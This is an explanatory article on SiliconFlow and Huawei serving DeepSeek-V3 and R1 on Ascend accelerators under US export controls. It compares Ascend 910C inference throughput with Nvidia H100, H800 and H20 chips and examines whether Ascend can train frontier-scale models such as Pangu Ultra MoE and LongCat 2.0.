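# What SiliconFlow's Ascend-based DeepSeek serving showed about Chinese compute under US export controls

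## What did SiliconFlow and Huawei put into service in February 2025?

On 1 February 2025 SiliconFlow and Huawei Cloud began selling access to the AI models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, hosted the models. Huawei Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, supplied the computing power from its own Ascend processors. The models came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that lets anyone download and run them. Microsoft and Amazon were adding R1 to their own clouds at about the same time, but the Chinese service ran on Chinese chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia.

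DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, erasing $592.7 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history (Xinmin Weekly, 2025). The magazine put the cost of training V3 at only $5.576 million, on Nvidia chips of restricted capability. Five days after the crash, SiliconFlow, a start-up, was offering both models without Nvidia chips. Some commentators concluded that Chinese chips could now replace Nvidia's, or that the export controls were failing, while others thought the launch had shown very little.

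### Training a model and running one

Training a model means computing its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from a very large body of text. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference or serving. SiliconFlow and Huawei served DeepSeek's V3 commercially on Chinese chips, but they did not train it. DeepSeek had already done that on American chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, states that they used 2,048 Nvidia H800 accelerators (chips built for AI computation).

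Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and can process all its tokens together, so the chip's arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch parameters from memory again at every step, so memory speed often matters more. A user experiences prefill as the wait before the answer starts and decode as the speed at which the text appears.

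The operator also cares about throughput, the number of tokens per second each accelerator produces across all users. Grouping many requests into a batch raises throughput because one fetch of the parameters serves every request in the batch, but each user then waits longer between tokens.

V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost cutting methods for V3 large model training in new paper* (2025), the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other experts. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 671 gigabytes, far more than a single accelerator holds. Amazon demonstrated its version on a machine with eight Nvidia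 H200s and 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory in total, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia out?*.

The model also stores about 70 kilobytes in memory for each token of a conversation in progress, so a thousand users with 10,000 tokens each would need some 700 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. Batching is also harder because the users' tokens are spread among the experts, and each expert gets a full batch only when a great many people are using the model at once. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore cheap per token only for an operator with a large pool of linked accelerators and enough customers to keep it busy.

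### The chips and the export rules

The relevant Huawei accelerators are the Ascend 910B and the later 910C, which joins two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. The Nvidia chip used for comparison is the H100, and the H800 and H20 are variants of it for the Chinese market.

Nvidia designed those variants to comply with US export rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but had slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by their processing performance, which meant the H800 was restricted too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much lower arithmetic speed but fast memory, making it better suited to decode than to training. By early 2025 the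 H20 was the only one of these chips still available to Chinese model providers, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. H800s that had reached China earlier were still running there, and companies could rent them.

### From H800s to Ascend

SiliconFlow runs other companies' models on other companies' chips and charges customers by the token. Its software adapts the models to different processors, manages memory and batches requests. The founder, Yuan Jinhui, had worked at Microsoft Research Asia and in 2017 started OneFlow, which tried to make training large neural networks more efficient. The internet company Meituan later bought OneFlow, and Yuan and former colleagues set up SiliconFlow in August 2023 to work on running models instead of training them (Hu, *SiliconFlow does AI integration*).

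Around the release of V3 in December 2024, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng advised Yuan to prepare H800 capacity for it. Yuan says he put the cost at five to six million yuan a month and declined. That sum would rent roughly 500 H800s at two dollars per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate V3's training cost, which gives a sense of the scale needed to serve the model efficiently. SiliconFlow would have been renting them for a model that might have found no customers. In its 2026 application to list in Hong Kong, the company reported 2024 revenue of 7.3 million yuan, so one month's rent would have consumed most of that year's revenue.

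Customer demand for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 surged in January 2025 and overwhelmed some services. SiliconFlow had passed up the H800s, and its engineers and Huawei's spent the Lunar New Year holiday, which began in late January, getting the models to run on Ascend chips.

That is quick for such a port. Chinese accelerators each come with their own software, so engineers who move a model from Nvidia's chips have to adapt and retune the routines that do the computing. It is less clear how much of this groundwork SiliconFlow had done beforehand. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025), the company was serving V3 on Ascend as early as December 2024, but SiliconFlow itself dates its first DeepSeek service on domestic chips to 2025. The digest may have given the model's release date as the start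 of the Ascend service.

According to the same digest, SiliconFlow served DeepSeek's previous model, V2, on Nvidia H100s and moved to Ascend because of cost. The digest is machine-written and therefore weak evidence, but it agrees with Yuan's account that SiliconFlow turned to Ascend because the Nvidia option looked too expensive. Neither account suggests that SiliconFlow's engineers had compared the two chips and found Huawei's better.

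### What the companies claimed, and at what price

Huawei Cloud announced that the models performed as well as "DeepSeek models run on global premium graphic processing units". Jiang (2025), in *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China’s bid for AI autonomy*, reported the statement for the South China Morning Post, along with SiliconFlow's prices in yuan per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
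|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (discounted) | 1 | 2 |

A million tokens of R1's output thus cost about two US dollars. American providers were charging $7 per million tokens for R1, according to AleksandarK's *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference*, a news item on the hardware site TechPowerUp. The item attributed the difference partly to cheaper Chinese accelerators.

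SiliconFlow's prices don't establish what the hardware cost to run. R1 and V3 share an architecture, so a token of output takes roughly the same computing on either, yet SiliconFlow charged eight times as much for R1's. R1 tends to write at length before it answers, which makes each token somewhat more expensive to produce, but hardly eight times more. At least one of the two prices must have reflected something other than the cost of the hardware, and SiliconFlow described V3's as a discount. The company was also running at a loss, so neither price necessarily covered its costs.

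The claim of parity is also ambiguous. It could mean that the models gave equally good answers on Ascend, which a careful port should achieve on almost any chip. It could mean that text reached the user at the same speed, which an operator can manage with slower chips by using more of them or putting fewer users in each batch. Or it could mean equal throughput per accelerator, and only this would make an Ascend chip the equal of an Nvidia one. The term "global premium" GPUs is vague too, since an H100 has several times the arithmetic throughput of an H20 and Huawei did not say which it meant.

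### What they left out

Neither company named the chips, as Jiang noted at the time. On its website, Huawei said only that its Ascend cloud service could use various hardware, including server clusters, AI modules and accelerator cards.

Soon afterwards, AleksandarK wrote that the service ran on the Ascend 910B and credited the South China Morning Post, although Jiang's report there identifies no chip. AleksandarK's item also lists prices of one yuan for input and four for output, which match neither model in Jiang's report, so it is a poor source for details of the launch. TechRadar referred to "Ascend 910x" accelerators, which reads more like a label for the family than a product name.

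The service may have run on the 910B, the 910C, or a mixture of the two. The difference matters when comparing performance per accelerator, because a 910C contains two dies, so a figure for one covers about twice as much silicon as a figure for a 910B.

Jiang's report of the two statements also doesn't give the throughput, the delay between tokens or the number of accelerators, all of which are needed to check the parity claim. A customer could have timed the responses to their own requests, but couldn't have told how many chips produced them. In June 2025, researchers from Huawei and SiliconFlow published detailed measurements of a linked system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. The launch announcement doesn't connect the February service to that system, so those measurements can't be used to check the earlier claim.

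SiliconFlow grew from 127,133 registered users at the end of 2024 to 9.2 million a year later. Its average daily traffic rose from 47.8 billion tokens in December 2024 to 163.1 billion in December 2025. Users grew about 72-fold but tokens only about 3.4-fold, so many of the new users must have used the service lightly or left. These totals cover every model and every type of chip on the platform, including Nvidia's, so they don't measure how much work the Ascend chips did.

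### Who had an interest in the claim

Huawei had an obvious reason to advertise its chips, and it was also a part-owner of SiliconFlow. *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of SiliconFlow's listing application, lists a 4.07% stake held by Hubble Technology, a fund managed by a wholly owned subsidiary of Huawei's parent company.

Hubble first invested in SiliconFlow in a financing round that the company agreed in two parts, on 24 May 2024 and 16 January 2025. Judging by the share counts, the January part came to 268,680 shares, which is exactly what Meituan's investment vehicle held. Hubble therefore almost certainly invested under the May agreement, about eight months before the launch. It invested again in the round that SiliconFlow agreed in May and June 2025.

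Huawei's stake is too small to make SiliconFlow a Huawei company. Alibaba owns more of it, and Biren, a rival chip designer, became a shareholder in 2026. Still, Huawei was both a supplier to SiliconFlow and an investor in it, and these were the two companies that vouched for the service.

SiliconFlow's other shareholders also gained from the launch. The January 2025 financing valued the company at 985 million yuan, including the new investment. The next round, a few months later, valued it at 2 billion yuan before new investment. SiliconFlow attributes the increase mainly to being the first in its industry to offer DeepSeek R1 and V3 on domestic chips.

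## How close did Ascend chips come to the H100 and H800 in serving DeepSeek-R1?

In February 2025, Huawei and SiliconFlow were claiming parity with high-end GPUs, while news sites repeated a lower estimate that an Ascend 910C gives about 60% of the inference performance of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* credited the estimate to DeepSeek. Qi, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, traced it to an article on AGIHunt, a WeChat account, and the market research firm TrendForce pointed to the same account. Qi wrote of "reasoning tasks" rather than inference, probably because the Chinese word *tuili* means both.

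The 60% figure is plausible, but it is hearsay. According to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the DeepSeek reports behind it have since disappeared, so it is unclear which model DeepSeek ran, in what batches, or how fast each user received text. The news reports also quote "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" on the weaknesses of Chinese chips in training, but Jin's connection to the company is unconfirmed.

### The system in the June 2025 paper

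Detailed measurements came four months later in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow ran R1 on a machine of 384 linked 910Cs. They used 256 of the chips, 160 for decode and 96 for prefill. Separating the two phases lets an operator give each as many chips as it needs and stops one user's long prompt from delaying other users' answers.

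Each mixture-of-experts layer of R1 has 256 specialised experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert that processes every token. The 160 decode accelerators contained 320 dies, and the engineers put one expert on each die: the 256 specialised experts, 32 spare copies to even out the load, and 32 copies of the shared expert. Each die fetched only one expert's parameters per layer and applied them to all the tokens sent to it. With 96 requests per accelerator, about 15,000 were in progress at once, and an average specialised expert processed about 480 tokens at each step, so each fetch served many tokens. DeepSeek used the same approach on its H800s, but with 144 GPUs and three experts on each.

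The drawback is traffic, because at every such layer each token has to travel to the dies that hold its experts and the results have to travel back. Huawei connected all 384 accelerators through a switched network in which bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one. In a test with 256 dies, sending tokens out took 152 microseconds and collecting the results took 149, compared with 194 and 360 for DeepSeek's software on H800s. The saving of about 250 microseconds matters because the Ascend system took only about 1,260 to process a whole layer, although both systems hide part of the delay by computing on half of a batch while data for the other half is in transit.

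The engineers also had to change the model's number format, because DeepSeek designed R1 to run in FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format that the 910C doesn't support natively. They converted the heaviest calculations to INT8, which uses eight-bit whole numbers, and kept the parts most sensitive to rounding at 16 or 32 bits. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so a few very large numbers can force coarse rounding on all the others. The engineers rescaled the parameters to limit this without retraining the model.

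To check whether INT8 had reduced the model's accuracy, Zuo and colleagues compared the INT8 version with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks covering English, Chinese, mathematics and code. It scored lower on 11 and higher on five. The largest shortfall was 0.73 percentage points and the largest gain 2.13, both on Chinese tests. These differences look more like noise than lost ability, so the evidence supports parity in answer quality.

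### Speed per accelerator and speed per TFLOPS

Zuo and colleagues used published figures for the Nvidia chips. The H100 figures came from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. DeepSeek had published two sets of figures for the H800, one of averages from its live service and one from a "profile", or benchmark run. The last column shows throughput divided by the chip's peak TFLOPS, the most arithmetic operations it can perform per second, in trillions.

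| Phase | System | Tokens/s per accelerator | Tokens/s per peak TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | Ascend 910C | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Decode | H100, SGLang | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Decode | H800, live service | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| Decode | H800, profile | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| Prefill | Ascend 910C, measured | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| Prefill | Ascend 910C, ideal load balance | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| Prefill | H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 3.18 |
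| Prefill | H100, ideal load balance | 7,417 | 3.75 |
| Prefill | H800, live service | 4,026 | 2.03 |
| Prefill | H800, profile | 7,839 | 3.96 |

Per accelerator, the 910C reached 89% of the H100's throughput in decode and 90% in prefill. That is well above the rumoured 60%, though better software or different test conditions could explain the difference. Its decode throughput was 5% higher than that of DeepSeek's live service on the H800, but 16% lower than in DeepSeek's H800 profile.

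The paper's abstract gives the Ascend system's prefill speed as 6,688 tokens per second, a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the work. The same assumption raises the H100's figure to 7,417. The speed the engineers measured on the Ascend system was 5,655.

Tom's Hardware nonetheless reported that the Huawei cluster could outperform both the H800 and the H100. That conclusion depends on the last column, which divides throughput by peak compute. The ratios in the paper imply that the 910C peaks at about 1,504 TFLOPS in eight-bit arithmetic. The H100 peaks at 1,979, twice the 16-bit rate of 989 given in *SGEMM-cube* (2025). In decode, the ratio is 1.29 for the 910C (1,943 divided by 1,504) and 1.10 for the H100 (2,172 divided by 1,979), so the 910C ranks higher despite its lower throughput.

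A chip can score well on this ratio just because it has less arithmetic capacity. Suppose Huawei had built the 910C with half the arithmetic units and decode had slowed by a third as a result. The chip would have been worse, yet its ratio would have risen from 1.29 to 1.72. Engineers can use the ratio to see how much of a chip's capacity goes to waste, but an operator can't use it to work out how many chips to buy.

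### How far to trust the numbers

Huawei and SiliconFlow ran the Ascend tests on their own system and didn't run the Nvidia chips alongside it. Ascend's only clear lead in speed per accelerator was over DeepSeek's live service, but that comparison used a test with full batches for Ascend and an average over real traffic for DeepSeek.

Some differences in conditions favoured Nvidia. SGLang's H100 run used batches of 128 requests per accelerator and delivered a token to each user about every 55.6 milliseconds. The Ascend run used batches of 96 and took 49.4 milliseconds. At the same delay per token, the H100's lead might have been smaller.

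Both results also depend on how often R1 guesses tokens correctly. R1 can propose an extra token at each decode step and check it at the next, and Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of these guesses would be right, which gives 1.7 tokens per step. SGLang's figure is based on the same assumption, so the two can still be compared, but the absolute speeds depend on how predictable the text is. If only half the guesses were right, the Ascend system would produce about 1,710 tokens per second per accelerator, and the delay would rise above 50 milliseconds.

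The 910C produced about 970 tokens per second per die, or 45% of the single-die H100's throughput. An operator who pays by the package needn't care about this gap, but it matters a great deal to a country that can manufacture only a limited number of dies.

The figure of 1,943 applies when each user receives about 20 tokens per second. When the engineers limited the delay per token to 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens per second, they had to cut the batch from 96 to eight, and throughput fell to 538. Nvidia's chips face the same trade-off. In one GPU configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user tenfold cut throughput about thirtyfold. The comparison with the H100 and H800 covers only delays of around 50 milliseconds, so it doesn't show how the 910C would rank in a faster service.

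### Why decode suits the 910C

The 910C has about 76% of the H100's arithmetic capacity but nearly the same memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 1.6 terabytes per second for each die, and *SMC-AI* (2026) lists 3.2 for the two-die package. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second.

A 910C must perform about 470 operations on each byte it fetches to keep all its arithmetic units busy, and an H100 must perform about 590. Decode often requires fewer than either, so some units on both chips sit idle, with more idle on the H100.

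If memory bandwidth were the only limit and both systems used it equally well, the 910C would reach 96% of the H100's throughput and have 26% higher throughput per peak TFLOPS. It actually reached 89% of the H100's throughput, and its lead per peak TFLOPS was about 18%, so the Ascend system did slightly worse than its memory bandwidth would suggest. For each terabyte per second of bandwidth, the H100 produced about 650 tokens per second, against 610 for the 910C.

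Tests of individual routines fit this explanation. In the attention calculation, which relates new text to the earlier part of the conversation, Huawei's code used 84.1% of the available memory bandwidth when memory was the bottleneck, compared with 89.6% for DeepSeek's code on the H800. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, the two used 65.4% and 66.7% of arithmetic capacity. Huawei's engineers had clearly tuned their software well, but it used a slightly smaller share of its chip's capacity than DeepSeek's code did on the H800.

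Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so memory bandwidth does little to explain the Ascend system's advantage over SGLang at that stage. The faster network and the tuning probably helped. But DeepSeek's profile on the H800 reached 3.96 tokens per second per TFLOPS, more than the 3.76 the Ascend system achieved in practice, so the advantage may be due to SGLang's software as much as to Nvidia's hardware.

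### Electricity, and the chip China could buy

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared Huawei's CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. By their figures, Huawei's system has almost twice the arithmetic capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but draws 4.1 times the power. It therefore uses 2.5 times as much power per unit of arithmetic capacity and 1.9 times as much per unit of bandwidth.

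The bandwidth figure is more relevant for decode, and it suggests that a token needs roughly twice the electricity on Huawei's machine. This compares only specifications, and Huawei's machine would have compared better with the H100 than with the GB200. Patel and colleagues argue that the extra power hardly constrains China, which is short of advanced chips but has plenty of electricity.

For a Chinese company choosing new hardware in early 2025, the practical alternative to the 910C was the H20, not the H100. Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported about 5,700 output tokens per second from a server with eight H20s running R1, or roughly 710 per chip. The 910C's 1,943 tokens per second is 2.7 times that. The two teams used different software, numbers of chips and operating conditions, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest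 that the 910C was the stronger chip for serving R1 in large batches.

The H20 also shows how misleading throughput per TFLOPS can be. Its peak is only 296 TFLOPS in eight-bit arithmetic, so Ant's result comes to about 2.4 tokens per second per TFLOPS, nearly twice the 910C's score and more than twice the H100's. That would rank the H20 first, even though Nvidia deliberately weakened it for China. Its 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth exceeds the 910C's, which may make the H20 more competitive in services that use small batches to respond quickly to each user.

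### Did low prices mean low costs?

The June measurements allow a rough check on SiliconFlow's launch prices, though they come from a different and probably more efficient system than the February service. At 1,943 tokens per second, one accelerator produces about seven million output tokens an hour. Those tokens would bring in 112 yuan at R1's price of 16 yuan per million, but only 14 yuan at V3's discounted price of two yuan. Fourteen yuan is about two US dollars, the hourly rent DeepSeek assumed for an H800. So even with every decode accelerator fully loaded around the clock, V3's output price would have covered little more than an H800's rent. R1's price left a much larger margin, provided there was enough demand.

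SiliconFlow's listing application reports a gross margin of minus 24% for 2025, meaning the company spent 124 yuan on providing its services for every 100 yuan of revenue. The figure covers all of the company's business, including models that ran on Nvidia chips, so it doesn't show whether using Ascend chips made the losses larger or smaller.

### Serving on Ascend in 2026

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR is a cheaper chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT has faster memory for decode and training. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) examined how the 950DT ran DeepSeek's V4 models, which came out in April 2026.

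Only Nvidia's software could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on the day each was released. Huawei's software could also run V4 on its release day, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, initially reached only one or two tokens per second per user.

Shan and colleagues published a trace of the 950DT, a timeline of what each part of the chip was doing during decode. It shows that Huawei's engineers had overlapped much of the communication with computation, but it doesn't measure throughput. Shan and colleagues promised a direct comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 in a later article. Of the systems whose speeds they did publish, Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell product, was by far the fastest. Shan and Patel then benchmarked the 950PR's arithmetic and memory in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). They expect DeepSeek to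 rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the 950DT, along with figures from live operation. The figures cover two hours of traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the median wait for the first token of the answer was only 277 milliseconds. According to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the wait was short because the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input from earlier requests, which left fewer than 3,000 new tokens in an average prompt. Each accelerator read about 26,000 new tokens per second in prefill.

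That article's headline gives an output speed of 138 tokens per second "per card", but the text makes clear this is the speed of a single stream, and a card can serve many at once. Speed per stream is a poor guide to a chip's capacity. For example, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for a single request on one server of H20s, against 384 on the B300, a far more powerful Nvidia chip.

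Revenue per chip is a better indication of the remaining gap. DeepSeek calculated that each 950DT earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices and compared this with a published benchmark for a rival chip. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), the Huawei chip earned about a third as much as its rival, which the hardware requirements in the code suggest was a Blackwell GPU. This is a rough measure because revenue also depends on prices and on how much of the input is already stored.

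MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, has made a claim that is much more favourable to Huawei. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that M4 reached 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, level with competing models on the GB300. But MiniMax compared its own model on one chip with other companies' models on another, and a model that needs less computing per token can make up for a slower chip.

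Nvidia now has much faster chips than those in the 2025 comparison, so a Huawei chip that matched the H100 would still be far behind. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that the GB300 has eight times the prefill throughput of an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory.

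## Does serving a model on Ascend show that China can train one without Nvidia?

SiliconFlow's launch set off a rush to serve DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, concludes that this "proved domestic silicon was sufficient". Measurements from 2025 broadly support that conclusion for serving. SiliconFlow's serving of R1 doesn't show that Chinese chips are sufficient for training, because DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips.

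DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so the research group Epoch AI treats the V3 run as R1's pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days, and later stages brought V3's total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, to turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek then ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 more hours to train R1 itself.

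### What training adds to serving

A chip that serves a model runs each token forward through the parameters and leaves them unchanged. Training starts with the same forward pass, but the software then compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and works backward through every layer to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which the chips must either keep in memory or recalculate.

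Training depends more on arithmetic speed than inference does. Huawei's Pangu language-model team simulated about 10,000 model designs on Ascend hardware and reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that, for the best designs, arithmetic usually limited training and memory access usually limited inference. This puts the 910C at a disadvantage in training, because it has only about 76% of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

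Even the 76% figure overstates the 910C's capacity for training, because it compares the two chips' eight-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in FP8. The engineers who served R1 on the 910C could substitute INT8, but that format is poorly suited to training because the values in a backward pass vary widely in size. A developer training on the 910C would normally use 16-bit numbers. If the chip's 16-bit rate is half its eight-bit rate, as on the H100, it has about 38% of the H800's FP8 capacity.

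The chips in a training run also have to stay in step, whereas copies of a served model run independently. Each copy may span many chips, like the 160 decode accelerators in the June 2025 test, but an operator that loses one of ten copies can send its users to the other nine. In training, thousands of chips work on one set of parameters and must combine their results before the next step can begin. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which takes at least 350,000 consecutive steps. At any step, one slow chip can hold up all the others. If a chip fails, the whole run may stop, and the engineers have to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

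*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, reports how much time this coordination takes on 910Cs. Before the institute's engineers optimised their software for training V4-Pro, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Combining partial results took 25.2% of working time, passing data between chips that held different layers took 19.2%, and traffic between experts, which Huawei's network had handled so well in serving, took only 7.6%. Fast expert traffic in a serving test is therefore a poor guide to how well the same machine will train.

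Numerical errors are also more dangerous in training. A faulty calculation during serving usually spoils one answer, but in training it can change the parameters and so affect every later step. Engineers watch for sudden spikes in the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and after a bad one they may have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. DeepSeek reports that it never had to do this with V3.

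The cause of a spike is hard to find if the same calculation gives slightly different results each time. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. DeepSeek's engineers found that this happened mainly in the backward pass and rewrote the code to keep the order the same. Such code depends closely on the chip, so a company that changes chips has to redo much of the work.

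### Huawei's success and DeepSeek's reported failure

Huawei had trained a large model on Ascend by May 2025. Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token, so it is close to V3 in size and design. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reports a utilisation of 30.0%, meaning that the model's calculations used 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity. An earlier setup with about 4,000 chips had reached 18.9%. In Huawei's tests the model performed about as well as R1, scoring 81.3% against R1's 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.3% against R1's 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

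This is much better evidence about training than anything SiliconFlow did, but the run was slow for the amount of hardware it used. The 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 each. Each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens per second when training V3, based on the GPU-hours in DeepSeek's report. After a small adjustment for the difference in model size, an H800 did about six times as much work per second as an Ascend chip.

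DeepSeek's use of FP8 explains part of that gap. The Pangu team also designed its model around the 910B and probably trained it on that chip, and a two-die 910C might cut the ratio to about three. The utilisation figure doesn't show this difference in speed. By the usual approximation, DeepSeek's H800s reached only about 17% of their peak FP8 rate, yet they were far faster than the Ascend chips.

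Three months later, the Financial Times reported, citing three unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after R1 came out. The company ran into "persistent technical issues" and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Huawei's chips for inference. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

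The causes are less certain. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions unstable chips and slow links between them, but attributes these complaints to outside analysts. It also cites Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, as saying that Huawei's software is weak.

Both accounts can be true. Huawei chose Pangu's layer count and dimensions to suit its chips, and its own engineers knew the software. DeepSeek had built its training system around Nvidia hardware and would have had to adapt it to Ascend. If the report is accurate, Ascend could train a large model in the first half of 2025, but an outside company with very capable engineers still couldn't rely on it for training.

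### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

Press accounts of V4's release in April 2026 disagree about how much of the model's training used Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on them, and Fortune's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek itself had said so. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* carries a narrower statement from Huawei to Reuters that Huawei's chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) described the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown.

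DeepSeek's technical report doesn't show that China can train a model without Nvidia. It mentions Ascend when describing a way to overlap communication with computation in mixture-of-experts layers, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The reported speed-ups, 1.50 to 1.73 times in general use, are for inference. The section on pre-training V4-Flash lists the optimiser, batch sizes and learning rates, but no hardware.

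However, DeepSeek's engineers evidently wrote at least part of the training code for Nvidia GPUs. To make the backward pass repeatable, they gave each "SM" its own buffer, and SM, short for streaming multiprocessor, is Nvidia's name for a processing unit in its GPUs. Most likely DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascend for some later stage of V4-Flash, which would also make Huawei's statement true.

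### LongCat 2.0

The best evidence for large-scale training on Chinese chips comes from the internet company Meituan. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), by the Chinese technology newsletter Tech Buzz China and the analyst Ryan Cunningham, examines whether the claim is plausible.

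LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for an average token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and a backward pass about four. The total is therefore:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

The formula leaves out some of the work, such as attention, so this figure is rough. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3's pre-training. If Meituan's account is true, Meituan has now trained a model on Chinese chips with about three times the computation used for the one SiliconFlow served in February 2025.

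Meituan didn't name the chip but disclosed that it had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the Ascend 950. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the 910B, with 64 gigabytes, is the most likely candidate, though another Chinese company's accelerator could fit.

On that assumption, they estimate that the run took about 33 days. They assume 30% utilisation, a figure taken from Huawei's Pangu run. They also assume that the cluster was making progress 40% to 75% of the time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays.

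The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. A 910B should reach about 376 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, a quarter of the 910C's eight-bit rate. At 30% utilisation, 50,000 of them would need about 21 days without interruptions, or 28 to 52 days allowing for lost time. Scaling up the Pangu run's tokens per second gives about 41 days before any interruptions, so 33 days may be optimistic.

Meituan reports that the run finished without a rollback or an unrecoverable loss spike. DeepSeek reportedly couldn't get that kind of reliability from Ascend a year earlier. But Meituan hasn't disclosed the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how much time or hardware the run wasted. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham place the finished model near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and well below the leading systems. The gap may reflect Meituan's data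 and methods as much as its chips.

### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

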